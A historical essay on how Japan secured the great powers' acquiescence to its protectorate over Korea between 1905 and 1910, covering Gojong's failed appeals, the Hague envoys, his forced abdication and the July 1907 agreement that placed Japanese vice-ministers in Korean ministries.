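In 1907 Gojong sent envoys to Europe to ask other governments to reject the 1905 treaty. Recognition is a government's acceptance that a state, or an arrangement between states, has legal standing. A government that withholds it can make a protectorate awkward to run by keeping its legation open, writing to the protected state's old foreign ministry and refusing to honour what the protector signs on that state's behalf. But it will do so only if it has a reason to object and the protected state can reach it. Japan had bargained with the three powers most likely to object before it signed the treaty with Korea, and the treaty then took away Korea's official means of reaching them.

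### The bargains of 1905

Russia and Britain had both endorsed Korean independence. In the protocol of April 1898, printed in *Directory and Chronicle*, Russia and Japan recognised Korea's "entire independence" and promised not to interfere directly in its internal affairs. Britain and Japan declared in their first alliance that they were "specially interested" in Korea's independence and territorial integrity, according to "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement of Alliance of 1902* (1902). Each power valued these promises mainly because they kept a rival out of Korea. Between 1905 and 1910 Japan replaced them with a series of bargains.

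| Date | Other party | What Japan obtained on Korea | What the other party obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1905 | United States (Taft–Katsura memorandum) | Private approval of a Japanese veto over Korea's treaties | A denial of Japanese designs on the Philippines |
| 12 August 1905 | Britain (renewed alliance) | Recognition of its right to guide, control and protect Korea | Support for its position in India, and equal trade in Korea |
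| 5 September 1905 | Russia (Treaty of Portsmouth) | Acceptance of its predominance | Peace without paying an indemnity |
| 10 June 1907 | France | General support for its position on the Asian mainland | The same support for its own position, including Indochina |
| 30 July 1907 | Russia (public and secret agreements) | A secret promise not to obstruct closer ties with Korea | Recognition of its interests in northern Manchuria and Outer Mongolia |
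| 30 November 1908 | United States (Root–Takahira notes) | Acceptance of the existing state of affairs in the Pacific | Respect for its Pacific possessions |
| 29 August 1910 | Powers with treaties or trading privileges in Korea | No effective opposition to annexation | Unchanged customs duties for ten years |

The American memorandum came from a conversation in Tokyo on 27 July 1905 between Katsura and William Howard Taft, the American secretary of war. In the abridged text from "The World and Japan" Database's *The Taft-Katsura Agreement* (1905), Taft remarked that Japan's only interest in the Philippines, then an American possession, would be to see a strong and friendly nation govern them. Katsura agreed and denied that Japan had any aggressive designs on the islands. Later he told Taft that Korea, if left to itself, would resume making careless agreements with other powers and cause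 another war. Taft replied that, in his personal opinion, Japanese troops should establish a "suzerainty" over Korea, requiring Japan's consent to its foreign treaties. He thought President Theodore Roosevelt would agree, but said he had no authority to promise it.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Taft-Katsura Memorandum*, Katsura most likely drafted the agreed record of the conversation, and Taft wired it to Secretary of State Elihu Root on 29 July. Kim writes that two days later Roosevelt cabled Taft that he would confirm every word and told him to let Katsura know. The public learned of the memorandum only in the 1920s, after the historian Tyler Dennett found it in the archives.

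Writers disagree about whether the Taft-Katsura memorandum was an agreement. Kim calls it a secret pact that exchanged Korea for the Philippines and bypassed the Senate, which has to approve American treaties. The writer James Bradley also called it a secret treaty, and HNN's *What Historians Make of James Bradley's Claims About Teddy Roosevelt's Responsibility* collects specialists' replies. Lewis Gould wrote that there was "no bargain as such". John Gilbert Reid, who published Taft's full telegram in 1940, held that it placed no obligations on the United States. But Sadao Asada, who rejected most of Bradley's argument, still described American approval of Japan's suzerainty "in return for" the Japanese disavowal. The memorandum has long stood for American betrayal among Koreans, and Seeley and Larsen, in *Imagining a Controversy*, find that scholars' reminders that Taft was giving his "personal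 opinion" have done little to change that.

Gould is right about the form. Neither statement depends on the other, and neither government gave up anything it was using. Roosevelt had already written in January 1905 that the United States could not intervene for the Koreans, who "could not strike one blow in their own defense". But once he had confirmed Taft's words, it mattered little that Taft had spoken without authority, because Katsura now knew that Washington would not object. For his purposes, that was nearly as good as a treaty. Taft had approved only a Japanese veto over Korea's treaties, which would have left Korea with its own diplomats. Japan took more than that in November, and the United States still did not object.

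Britain gave its approval in a public treaty. The FCDO's *Agreement between the United Kingdom and Japan* (1905), from the British foreign ministry's treaty series, no longer mentions Korean independence, although its preamble still upholds China's. In Article III, Britain recognised Japan's right to take whatever measures of "guidance, control, and protection" in Korea Japan thought necessary to "safeguard and advance" its interests. Article IV gave Britain a similar freedom near the Indian frontier. The two allies also promised to fight together if a third power attacked either's interests in eastern Asia or India.

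Article III of the Anglo-Japanese alliance required only that Japan's measures in Korea not conflict with equal opportunity for the trade of all nations. Britain could therefore complain under the article if Japan shut out British cotton, but not if Japan took over Korean courts.

Russia had the most reason to object, but it had lost the war. In the peace treaty signed at Portsmouth, New Hampshire, it acknowledged Japan's predominance in Korea and agreed not to obstruct Japanese measures there. It obtained for Korea only the declaration in the minutes that Japan would act in agreement with the Korean government. Once Japan could produce a signed treaty with Korea, Russia would have had to prove that the agreement was not genuine. In 1906 Russia was still arguing with Japan over whether the Japanese or the Korean emperor should accept its consul in Seoul.

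### Appeals to the United States

Gojong placed most of his hopes in the United States because of a promise in its 1882 treaty with Korea. If other powers dealt "unjustly or oppressively" with either government, the other was to "exert their good offices, on being informed of the case", to bring about a friendly settlement. Good offices are a third state's help in bringing two governments to an understanding, and do not include a promise to fight. *The International Status of Korea*, an editorial comment in the *American Journal of International Law* in 1907, notes that Korea had invoked the clause in 1894. The United States offered its good offices, but China and Japan still went to war. Given that precedent, Korea could expect the United States to hear its appeal, but probably not to rescue it.

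Korea first appealed during the 1905 peace talks at Portsmouth. Two Korean ministers arranged for a young emissary, Syngman Rhee, later the first president of South Korea, to go to the United States and ask for a place at the talks. Rhee and a companion, Yun Pyŏng-gu, gave Roosevelt a petition in person, but Washington declined to act on the ground that they had no authority to represent the emperor. Korea still controlled its own diplomacy that summer, so it could have fixed this problem by properly appointing them.

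Gojong's next messenger was Hulbert, the American teacher, who had helped to guard him after the murder of Queen Min in 1895 and become a confidant. On 16 October 1905 Gojong wrote a letter to Roosevelt for Hulbert to deliver. The original turned up in the Library of Congress in April 2026, together with Hulbert's six-page English translation, according to The Korea Times' *Gojong's 1905 letter to US president found after 121 years* (2026). Gojong wrote in Chinese, and Hulbert later said this was a precaution against Japanese surveillance. Gojong argued that Japan claimed to be "an enlightened power" and would lose its moral prestige if it broke its word. He asked Roosevelt to "refuse to become a party to the further degradation of this Empire".

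Hulbert later regretted asking Edwin Morgan, the American minister in Seoul, to send the letter in the legation's pouch, because Morgan reported the mission to Washington on 19 October. Root did not see Hulbert until 25 November, two days after Japan's legation gave notice of the treaty, and then refused to help. Kim believes that the State Department deliberately put Hulbert off until the notice arrived. The dates fit this, and the department had known for weeks that he was coming. But by Kim's own account, Japan and Korea had signed the treaty just before Hulbert reached Washington, so a prompt interview could not have prevented the signing, though it would have given Korea a chance to be heard before the United States accepted the result.

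Gojong then ordered Min Yŏng-ch'an, Korea's minister in Paris, to Washington. In December officials there told him that he was not "legally entitled" to make a request for Korea. Gojong also had a telegram sent to Hulbert to pass to the American government. It was sent from Chefoo, beyond the reach of Japan's telegraph clerks in Korea. It described the treaty as "extorted at the point of the sword and under duress" and denied that Gojong had ever consented. The State Department had the message by 14 December. Five days later it told Min that the United States would not use its good offices.

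Dennett thought it would be difficult to fault Root's and Roosevelt's reasoning on "the facts before them", and he blamed Gojong for Korea's fate. A government does need some assurance that a messenger speaks for the state he claims to represent. But the 1882 clause took effect when the United States was "informed of the case", and Root had information from his own official, Morgan, who had reported on 21 November that Japanese gendarmes and police surrounded the buildings where the talks took place, and that the Korean ministers could not be thought to have acted "entirely as free agents". Root could have asked Japan about this without accepting anyone's credentials. The clause required only diplomatic help of that kind, and Kim's account gives no sign that he provided it.

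### The closing of the legations

On 24 November, a week after the date on the treaty, the State Department ordered Morgan to close the American legation. The next day, the day of Hulbert's interview, Root announced in *The Secretary of State to the Diplomatic Officers of the United States* (1905) that American diplomatic business concerning Korea would now go through the Japanese foreign office. In the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram received from the Japanese Minister for Foreign Affairs*, Japan thanked Root for "promptly taking the initiative" in withdrawing. The United States, the first Western power to open a legation in Seoul, was also the first to leave. According to Kim, other diplomats there compared the Americans to rats running from a wreck.

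Japan had made it easy for the powers to withdraw their diplomats from Korea. In the declaration printed by the Office of the Historian, it promised to see that Korea's treaties were respected and not to harm the powers' legitimate commercial and industrial interests. An American with a mine in Korea could expect to keep it, and his government could now take any complaint to a ministry in Tokyo that was better able to act on it. But Korea lost foreign diplomats who could watch events in the capital, talk to the emperor and carry a letter out of the country.

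Korea's own legations closed next. On 12 December the Japanese chargé d'affaires in Washington announced the withdrawal of Korea's legation and consulates in the United States, in a letter published by the U.S. Department of State. Yi Wan-yong, Korea's acting foreign minister, recalled the last Korean diplomats in Washington and gave the instructions for handing over the legation. He belonged to the cabinet that Itō had pressed into accepting the treaty. Korea now had no recognised diplomat in Washington to dispute it.

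Foreign consuls stayed in Korea, but they too had to deal with Japan. Wilson (1906), in *Chargé Wilson to the Secretary of State*, reported from Tokyo that from 1 February 1906 they had to take to the Residency-General the local business they had previously raised with the Korean government in Seoul. Much of a consul's local business concerned taxes, land and the conduct of officials. Recognition therefore removed a check on Japan and also sent foreigners' complaints about Korean administration to Itō's office, even before he arrived in Seoul.

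### Secret letters and the Geneva signature

With no legation of his own, Gojong tried a lobbyist, a journalist and Hulbert again. At the end of November 1905, two of his confidants went to an American company in Seoul. The company sent a coded message for Horace Allen, Morgan's predecessor as American minister, from Shanghai to its head office in San Francisco. The message seems to have proposed that the United States and Britain share the protectorate with Japan. The papers for Allen included blank letters stamped with the imperial seal. Allen received $10,000 and was to find a lawyer or former politician prominent enough to change Roosevelt's mind. He found nobody suitable and began to fear for his safety. In February 1906 he resigned and returned the remaining money.

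The journalist was Douglas Story of the London newspaper *The Tribune*. On 29 January 1906 Gojong gave him a sealed statement, which Story took to the British legation in Beijing. Kim writes that Japanese agents tried to kill Story on the way. In the statement Gojong denied having consented to the treaty, opposed the appointment of a Resident-General and offered to accept a joint protectorate by the powers for up to five years. *The Tribune* printed the full text in December 1906, and a Korean newspaper, the *Taehan Maeil Sinbo*, followed in January 1907. Japan denied that the statement was genuine.

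Because Washington had objected to his earlier messengers, Gojong gave Hulbert full powers when he appointed him special envoy in June 1906. He also prepared letters to the heads of nine states that had treaties with Korea, declaring the 1905 treaty void and proposing to take Japan before an international tribunal. Kim describes the letters as sent, but Hulbert later said that the emperor's abdication prevented their delivery, and the originals stayed among Hulbert's papers. Delivery might not have helped much, because the arbitration court at The Hague could hear only disputes that both sides had agreed to submit, and Japan had no reason to agree.

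A Japanese diplomat's mistake in 1906 showed how completely Japan meant to replace Korea abroad. On 6 July, the delegate who signed the new Geneva Convention on wounded soldiers for Japan also signed it for the emperor of Korea. This was regular under Heilborn's theory of protectorates, since a protector could act in the protected state's name. But in October Japan declared the Korean signature void, even though Korea still existed as a state. According to the declaration, reprinted in *The International Status of Korea*, Korea no longer had any relations or obligations under the convention except through Japan, and listing its emperor as a party was incompatible with its actual position. The comment in the journal endorsed the declaration and concluded that Korea had "disappeared as an equal in the family of nations".

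### The Hague, 1907

The Second Peace Conference opened at The Hague in June 1907, with more than forty states attending. Gojong sent three envoys: Yi Sang-sŏl, a former official who led the mission; Yi Chun, a judge; and Yi Wi-jong, a young diplomat educated in France. They carried the emperor's written authority, so nobody could dismiss them for lacking papers, as Washington had dismissed Rhee. Hulbert also travelled to Europe and sought support for them.

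The Korean envoys could not get into the conference. Russia, which might have been expected to help, had strictly ordered its representatives not to deal with them. The Russian foreign minister, Alexander Izvolsky, wanted a reconciliation with Japan and was close to concluding one. Other delegations also refused to support admitting the Koreans, and Japan's delegates worked to keep them out. The envoys were refused on the ground that Japan represented Korea abroad under the 1905 treaty.

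This reasoning was circular. The envoys had come to argue that the treaty was void because Gojong had never consented to it. The conference could hear them as Korea's representatives only if Korea could still send envoys, and it had already accepted that Korea could not. On this view, only Japan could bring Korea's complaint against Japan. When someone contests a guardianship, a court avoids this problem by letting the ward appear for that purpose, because otherwise a false guardian could never be challenged. The delegates could have heard the Koreans only on whether the treaty was valid. But a diplomatic conference had no duty to do so, and the leading delegations came from governments that had already closed their legations in Seoul.

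The envoys were shut out of the official sessions, so they went to the press. *Courrier de la Conférence*, a newspaper produced by peace campaigners at The Hague, ran several stories about them. On 8 July Yi Wi-jong described Korea's treatment under Japanese control to the Cercle International, a gathering of peace activists that included the Austrian writer Bertha von Suttner. The audience passed a resolution of sympathy with Korea. Yi Chun died in The Hague soon afterwards. Kim describes the cause as unknown.

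The publicity reached many people who had heard little of Korea, but it changed no government's policy. Itō used the mission as grounds for forcing Gojong to abdicate. Diplomatic interests also affected newspaper coverage. According to Lone, consideration for the Anglo-Japanese alliance led the *Daily Mail* to hold back a telegram on Korea that the journalist F. A. McKenzie sent in September 1907.

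### From the agreements of 1907 to annexation

Japan also reached agreements with France in June 1907 and with Russia in July. The French agreement did not name Korea. Each side supported the other's position on the Asian mainland, which for France chiefly meant Indochina, and the improved relations also helped Japan to borrow in Paris. The Russian agreement of 30 July was much more important for Korea. In its secret part, Russia promised not to hinder the further development of Japan's political ties with Korea, six days after an agreement between Japan and Korea had given the Resident-General a veto over Korean laws. In return, Japan recognised Russian interests in northern Manchuria and Outer Mongolia. This gave Russia, the only neighbour that had sheltered Gojong in its legation, a reason not to help him again.

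American relations with Japan became more strained in these years, though not over Korea. Lone cites a British memorandum of February 1908 in which Roosevelt angrily complained that the Japanese had to "keep their people in their own country", referring to emigration to the United States. Japan wanted to calm these disputes. In October 1908, *Letter from John Callan O'Laughlin to Theodore Roosevelt* described a proposed agreement that would declare the Pacific an "international highway" and disavow any Japanese designs on the Philippines. The following month Root and Takahira, Japan's ambassador, exchanged notes in which both governments accepted the existing state of affairs in the Pacific, promised to respect each other's possessions there and supported China's independence. The notes did not mention Korea, though by then the existing state of affairs included Japanese control of Korean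 lawmaking and a war against Korean insurgents.

Russia raised the most serious objection to annexation. In the spring of 1910 Izvolsky repeatedly warned Motono Ichirō, Japan's envoy in St Petersburg, against it. He told the British ambassador that Motono would put on "a bulldog expression" and change his tone in response. But Russia needed Japan's cooperation in Manchuria, where Philander Knox, American secretary of state since 1909, had proposed putting the railways under international control. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, thought that Knox had "totally disregarded" Russian and Japanese interests there. On 4 July 1910 Russia and Japan signed another agreement to defend their positions in Manchuria, and Russia let the annexation go ahead. American pressure on Japan over Manchuria had drawn Russia and Japan together, which made opposition over Korea less likely.

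Britain was concerned about trade, because Korea's treaties with foreign powers would end with the Korean state, and foreign merchants would lose the low customs duties those treaties guaranteed. Japan responded in its *Declarations as to the Annexation of Korea to the Empire of Japan* (1910; "The World and Japan" Database), addressed to ten powers with treaties or trading privileges in Korea. It promised to keep the existing duties on foreign goods and port dues on foreign ships for ten years. It would also charge the same duties on goods moving between Korea and Japan, so that British exporters would not immediately face duty-free Japanese competition. During those ten years, foreign ships could carry cargo between Korea's open ports, and between those ports and Japan's. All but one of Korea's open ports would stay open, and Sinuiju would also open.

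These terms satisfied the condition Britain had attached to Article III in 1905. The powers did lose their consular courts, since foreigners in Korea would now come under Japanese jurisdiction, but Japan offered to let those courts finish cases already before them. In October, more than a month after the annexation took effect, Thomas O'Brien, the American ambassador in Tokyo, remarked sourly to his British colleague that there was "precious little" law and justice in Japan and that one could not expect much in Korea.

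In September 1910 Katsura wrote to Yamagata that the annexation seemed to have aroused feelings only among the Chinese, and that this could not be helped for the moment. Britain renewed its alliance with Japan in July 1911. The FCDO's *Agreement between the United Kingdom and Japan* (1911) refers to "important changes" since 1905, but its preamble does not name Korea's annexation as one of them.

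### Whether another power could have stopped Japan

Foreign opposition had stopped Japan in Korea before. *Politics of Annexation* (2022), a chapter in a history of colonial Korea, points out that Japan controlled Korea almost completely after defeating China in 1895, but that Britain and Russia contained Japan, each for selfish reasons. In 1905 the powers approved of Japan's occupation instead. The chapter treats foreign relations as Japan's main concern in deciding on annexation and considers Korean armed resistance militarily insignificant. If this is right, other governments' attitudes mattered a good deal to Japan. But Russia's ability to oppose Japan had also changed. In 1895 Russia had an undefeated army and a legation where the Korean king could take refuge, but ten years later it had just lost a war over Korea, and Japanese troops held the country.

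Halpin (2013), a former American consul in Busan, defends Roosevelt on these grounds. He was answering a South Korean historian who wanted civic groups to campaign against Roosevelt's Nobel Peace Prize, awarded for brokering the Treaty of Portsmouth. Halpin argues that Japan's ascendancy in Korea looked inevitable after it had sunk the Russian fleet, and that the United States, which had recently put down a revolt in the Philippines, was seeking the best terms it could get. This is a good argument against threatening Japan with war, but hardly anyone proposed doing so. It does not explain why the United States had to be the first to leave Seoul, or why Root could not ask Japan about Morgan's report. Asking would have risked little, though it would probably have achieved little by itself.

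Britain had more influence over Japan than the United States did. Japan needed the alliance while negotiating peace with Russia, and Lone notes that its overseas development depended on money from New York, London and Paris. In August 1905 Britain could have made its recognition conditional on an expiry date for any protectorate, or on a right for Korea to appeal to the treaty powers. Japan was willing to accept a condition, since it accepted one on trade in Article III. British ministers had little reason to ask for more, because they wanted Japanese support in India and did not expect an independent Korea to be stable. Japan might also have refused, since two months later its cabinet was ready to impose the protectorate even without Korea's signature.

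After 1905, therefore, probably no power could have restored Korea's full independence without being prepared to fight Japan. If Britain and the United States had acted together in the summer of 1905, they would have had a fair chance of limiting what Japan took. In January 1906 Gojong offered to accept a joint protectorate of no more than five years, which would have set an end date and let Korea appeal to more than one protecting power. But Britain and the United States had already recognised Japan as Korea's sole protector.

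## The emperor's removal and the agreement of July 1907

Gojong broke the 1905 treaty's ban on independent diplomacy by sending envoys to The Hague. The treaty set no penalty for a breach, but within a month of the envoys' arrival Gojong had lost his throne and Korea had agreed not to pass any law without the Resident-General's assent.

Itō had already warned the foreign minister, Hayashi Tadasu (not the Hayashi Gonsuke who signed the 1905 treaty), on 19 May 1907 that Gojong was sending Hulbert to the conference with a large sum of money. He had learned this partly from the French consul in Seoul. *Japan's Response to Korea's Dispatch of Special Envoy*, Han's study of Japanese diplomatic documents, also reports that when Itō heard that Korean envoys had reached The Hague, he thought it a good moment for Japan to take direct authority over Korea's taxation, courts and army.

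None of these had much to do with sending envoys abroad. Japan could have demanded an apology, or a say in how Gojong spent his private income. Its best argument for going further was that the emperor used his household money and his confidants to conduct secret diplomacy, so nobody could control Korea's foreign relations without controlling him. That is a fair argument for supervising the palace, but not for why Japan needed control of the courts.

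Itō also acted before he had proof. Japan's delegates at The Hague had an Osaka journalist try to authenticate and photograph the envoys' credentials, but he failed. A cable of 8 July, preserved in Papers Past, New Zealand's digitised newspaper archive, reported that Gojong had told Itō the credentials were forgeries, but also that he had paid the envoys' expenses. Historians still dispute whether the credentials were genuine, according to Katayama's (2009) study of Anglo-Japanese relations during the crisis. Few doubt that Gojong was behind the mission.

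### The decision in Tokyo

At an audience on 3 July, Itō told Gojong that he would do better to declare war on Japan openly than to reject its protection by underhand means. Three days later Itō sent a harsher message through Yi Wan-yong, by then prime minister. He said that the emperor alone was responsible for the mission, and that because it was a hostile act and a breach of the treaty, Japan had the right to declare war on Korea.

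Yi replied that it was enough to preserve the state and the people, and that there was no time to worry about the emperor himself. Itō reported to Tokyo that this seemed to mean abdication. In December 1906, Yi had already proposed deposing Gojong.

In his telegram of 7 July, Itō asked his government for a decision and suggested a treaty by which Korea would give up some of its powers over internal government. He was more cautious about an abdication and insisted that Japan must not be blamed for it, but he added that the Korean emperor's plots would never stop if nothing changed. He wanted the elder statesmen to discuss the question and the Japanese emperor to approve the answer. Han finds this unusual, because Tokyo normally left Korean policy to Itō.

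Prime Minister Saionji Kinmochi and five of his ministers met at the prime minister's residence on 10 July with the elder statesmen Yamagata, Matsukata, Inoue and Ōyama, and Katsura, the previous prime minister. Katayama reconstructs the discussion from the diary of the interior minister, Hara Takashi. Matsukata, Inoue and Ōyama wanted Japan to take real power over Korea's internal government and keep the emperor on the throne. Terauchi, the minister of war, wanted Gojong to abdicate in favour of the crown prince. The group agreed to take over internal government, left the decision about the emperor to Itō and sent Hayashi Tadasu to Seoul to explain.

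In its instructions of 12 July, Tokyo told Itō not to miss the chance to gain complete control of Korea's internal affairs, and let him choose the method according to conditions in Korea. The instructions came with two outlines, which Han believes Tokyo did not mean as strict alternatives.

| Option sent to Itō | Result by 24 July |
|---|---|
| **Main outline** | |
| Resident-General to exercise the emperor's powers over internal government | Not adopted |
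| Korean government to consult the Resident-General on important internal matters and take his guidance | Adopted, with his prior assent necessary |
| Japanese to be ministers of war and finance | Not adopted |
| **Second outline** | |
| Gojong to abdicate in favour of the crown prince | Carried out |
| Resident-General, as viceroy or regent, to countersign all policies | Veto adopted without the title |
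| Officials sent from Japan to run the main ministries as acting or deputy ministers | Japanese vice-ministers agreed |

The second outline added that it would be better for the Korean government to bring about the abdication itself. The deputies it proposed would also have authority inside the ministries, which went well beyond the role of the advisers Japan had relied on since 1904.

Han thinks that the Japanese government did not initially intend to remove Gojong and that public opinion persuaded it to do so. The *Osaka Mainichi*, the only Japanese newspaper with a correspondent at The Hague, reported the envoys' campaign in detail and demanded an apology and Gojong's abdication. Two years earlier, crowds had rioted in Tokyo over the peace with Russia. After Hayashi Tadasu left for Korea, the British, French and American ambassadors called at the foreign ministry and indicated that they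 would regard whatever Japan did as unavoidable. The government then told Hayashi to reach a decision with Itō quickly because the public was taking a hard line.

Han reads this as an order to carry out the second outline, but its only explicit instruction is to act quickly. On 18 July the vice-minister for foreign affairs, Chinda Sutemi, told the British ambassador, Claude MacDonald, that a promise of better behaviour from Gojong would not be enough, but that deposing or banishing him seemed too drastic. Chinda may have been hiding what he knew, but more likely Tokyo still had no settled view and had left the choice to Itō. The Japanese press was not unanimous either, and on 11 and 13 July the *Miyako Shimbun* criticised the idea of removing Gojong.

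### The abdication, 18 to 22 July

On 18 July Yi asked Gojong to abdicate because of the mission to The Hague, and suggested that he go to Tokyo to apologise. Gojong gave no definite answer, and the cable in the Lyttelton Times' *Korea* (1907) described him as unlikely to yield "without a struggle". The ministers argued that he had put the nation in danger. He called a council of Korean elder statesmen, who unanimously sided with the ministers. During the deliberations, five thousand people gathered at the front gates of the palace and were beaten back, according to the Colonist's *Korea, Abdication of Emperor* (1907). That night a rumour spread in Seoul that Japanese police had seized the palace, but the Japanese denied it.

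Gojong gave in on 19 July, but it is unclear whether he gave up the throne. The decree he approved that day, backdated to 18 July, delegated his authority to the crown prince as *daeri*, someone who acts in another's place. Earlier Korean kings had sometimes let an heir govern this way while they kept the throne. If the decree followed that practice, Gojong had appointed a regent and was still emperor. Archontology's *Korea*, a reference page on the Korean emperors, traces the decree and later documents through the official gazette.

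In the decree, the emperor complained bitterly about the men who had demanded it. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1907) printed a translation in which he called ministers "frequently improper men" and compared the danger to that of a person crossing ice. Riots broke out that afternoon. Korean soldiers fired on Japanese troops and exchanged shots with Japanese police, and Itō reported four policemen dead and more than thirty wounded.

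On 20 July, proxies performed the ceremony to transfer authority. Heavier fighting broke out that afternoon. The British consul-general, Henry Cockburn, put Japanese police losses at ten dead and thirty wounded, though his figures may include some of the previous day's casualties. A crowd burned down Yi Wan-yong's house. Cockburn thought the Japanese had been quite unprepared for the Korean army's resistance, and warned that about 3,000 Korean soldiers remained in the city.

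Japan treated the abdication as complete. Its foreign ministry told MacDonald on the morning of 20 July that Gojong had abdicated, and the Japanese emperor sent the new emperor his congratulations the next day. But Gojong did not approve a second decree, which effectively ended his reign, until 22 July. This decree was backdated to 19 July. The Korean ministers then asked the crown prince, known as Sunjong, to change his title from *daeri* to emperor, and he approved the change.

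The need for a second decree is good evidence that the first had not clearly ended Gojong's reign. The backdating hid the gap between a delegation of powers and an abdication, and made the documents match what Japan had already announced. At the formal enthronement on 27 August, Sunjong's government confirmed the decrees issued in between. The British journalist McKenzie saw no enthusiastic crowds there, and Gojong stayed away.

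### Itō's denial of responsibility

Itō claimed that he had taken no part in Gojong's removal. According to a cable of 20 July in Papers Past's *Korea and Japan*, he said that the cabinet had acted entirely on its own initiative, and that he had refused to intervene between Gojong and the ministers even when Gojong asked him to. The Japanese explanation was that the ministers feared annexation and had persuaded the emperor to step down to prevent it.

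Cockburn did not believe this, because the Korean cabinet held office only with Japanese support. Katayama thinks Cockburn underestimated the ministers. Yi had wanted Gojong gone for months, and his remark of 6 July shows that he was ready to act. Hara wrote in his diary that, according to Hayashi Tadasu, the Koreans, not the Japanese, had proposed the abdication, to escape a difficult position.

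Itō's statement may therefore be accurate about who made the demand in the palace, but it is misleading about almost everything else. He had threatened war on 6 July and told Tokyo that he was considering Gojong's abdication but wanted no blame for it. Tokyo had replied that it would prefer the Koreans to bring it about themselves. Having Korean ministers present the abdication while the Resident-General looked on satisfied both wishes. His refusal to intervene also counts against him, because Gojong evidently believed that one word from Itō would stop the ministers, and he was probably right.

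In *Korean Emperor's Attempts to Maintain the Independence of Korea*, Pak calls the Hague incident a pretext for overthrowing Gojong. This is largely fair, though the mission also gave Itō a real reason to want a different emperor. Gojong had been sending appeals abroad for almost two years, and neither Itō's audiences with him nor the attempted purge of his court had stopped him.

### The agreement of 24 July

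Itō and Hayashi Tadasu settled the terms of a new agreement, and Itō presented them to the Korean cabinet. Around the same time, three Japanese warships arrived at Chemulpo and landed troops and sailors bound for Seoul. The cables in Papers Past's *The Crisis in Korea* describe "consternation" and considerable opposition at court before the agreement was signed. Itō and Yi Wan-yong signed it on 24 July, two days after Sunjong became emperor, and it appeared in print the next day.

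It has seven articles, each a single sentence. The official English text is in "The World and Japan" Database.

Article I required the Korean government to "act under the guidance of the Resident-General in respect to reforms in administration". It covered much the same subject as the 1904 promise to adopt Japanese advice, but it made an important change by naming the Resident-General. Since 1905 his right to concern himself with internal government had depended on the ambiguous word *moppara* and on Japan's own regulations, and Korea now granted him that right in writing.

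The translation of "guidance" also matters. *The Korea-Japan Treaty of 1907*, a page from South Korea's foreign ministry, uses blunter wording, in which Korea must "follow the directions" of the Resident-General. The official English is closer to the ordinary sense of the Japanese word, *shidō*. But Itō's remarks a few days later support the Korean version. According to a summary in the Ashburton Guardian's *Korean Affairs* (1907), he denied that Japan was annexing Korea and explained that it was "formerly adviser, but is now directing".

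Under Article II, Korea was not to enact any law, ordinance or regulation, or take any "important measures of administration", without the Resident-General's prior assent. The South Korean translation omits "important", which would extend this veto to every administrative act. Even with the word included, the article did not say which measures were important, so a careful minister would have asked Itō about all of them.

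Article III separated judicial affairs from ordinary administration. Korean reformers had wanted this separation, but the article did not specify who the new judges would be.

Under Article IV, the Korean government needed the agreement of the Resident-General, Itō, to appoint or dismiss any high official. Article V required it to appoint the Japanese he recommended as Korean officials, with no limit on their number or rank. Article VI barred it from employing any other foreigner, including teachers like Hulbert, without his agreement.

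Article VII, the agreement's only apparent concession to Korea, ended the clause of August 1904 that had given the country a Japanese financial adviser. (The English text in the database misdates the 1904 agreement to 1905.) Japan no longer needed the adviser, because under Article V a Japanese could hold office in the finance ministry and issue orders to its staff himself.

### From advice to prior assent

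Suppose a Korean finance minister wanted to lower the land tax. Under the adviser agreement, he had to consult Megata first, and if Megata objected, Japan could demand that Korea follow its advice, as Korea had promised in 1904. The minister could still issue the law, though this would break the promise and leave Japan to decide how to respond. Under Article II of the 1907 agreement, he had no right to issue it until Itō agreed, so Japan could block the law without protest or threats if Itō left the draft unanswered.

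Guidance under Article I let Itō initiate reforms. If he wanted the land tax raised, he could tell the minister to raise it, and the minister was bound to act. Advice had also allowed Japan to propose reforms, but guidance implied continuing authority over the work while the ministry carried it out.

A veto alone would have let Itō block measures but not make Korean ministers carry out his own. They might have delayed every reform, as the imperial household had delayed its list of mines in 1906. The agreement's other articles made this much harder. If an obstructive minister left office, Itō could reject every proposed successor until he got one he liked, and the emperor could not remove a cooperative minister without Itō's agreement. Accounts of the agreement sometimes claim that Article IV let Itō dismiss ministers on his own authority. It did not, but he hardly needed that power because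 he controlled who could replace them.

Deadlock also hurt Korea more than Japan. The Korean government needed new measures to raise revenue, borrow money and pay for its programmes, while Japan already controlled the telegraphs and customs and had an army in the country, all of which it kept if no new measures passed.

The stated purpose of the agreement, which had no end date, was the "speedy development of the strength and resources of Corea". The protectorate was supposed to end once Korea was strong enough, but Korea now needed Japan's consent for every important step towards that strength.

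MacDonald wrote that Itō had become "the uncrowned King of Corea", an apt description. Tokyo had considered making him regent, which would have openly shown the world who governed Korea. Instead he received most of a regent's power, while Sunjong kept the title of emperor and Korean ministers kept signing the laws. MacDonald's only doubt was whether Itō would have trouble with the red tape of Japanese officials, whom he could now employ in large numbers.

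In Japan, the newspaper *Yorozu Chōhō* thought the agreement too mild and wanted further control. Businessmen including Shibusawa Eiichi prepared a celebration, but several newspapers asked them to cancel it out of regard for Korean feelings.

### The unpublished memorandum and the vice-ministers

An unpublished memorandum, agreed at the same time as the published articles, specified how many Japanese would enter the Korean government and which offices they would hold. The published articles included neither detail. The memorandum also removed the existing advisers and councillors from their duties.

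| Part of the government | Posts for Japanese |
|---|---|
| Every ministry | The vice-minister and several secretaries |
| Cabinet office | Several secretaries and assistant secretaries |
| National police | The head of the interior ministry's police bureau, one police commissioner and his deputy |
| Each province | An administrator, the head of police and several local secretaries |
| New courts | The president and chief prosecutor of the supreme court, the heads of the district courts, and many judges and clerks |
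| Nine new prisons | The governors and half of the remaining staff |

The two governments would decide later on further appointments in finance, policing and technical work. The memorandum's figures for the courts alone add up to well over 300 Japanese judges, prosecutors and clerks. Japan would also have an administrator and a police chief in each of Korea's thirteen provinces, where its advisers had always been weakest.

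The vice-ministers were the most important of these officials, and Japan had one in each ministry. A vice-minister ran the ministry's daily business under the minister, so he saw its papers, supervised its staff and could give orders in its name. Megata, by contrast, had needed Korean officials to act on his advice. If a Korean minister resisted his vice-minister, the Resident-General could refuse to approve whatever the minister wanted to do instead.

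This arrangement also explains why Japan could do without the Japanese ministers of war and finance that the main outline had suggested. A Japanese finance minister in a cabinet of Koreans would have been an obvious sign of foreign rule. A vice-minister attracted less attention and had more contact with the staff. The published agreement did not disclose that every ministry was to have a Japanese vice-minister.

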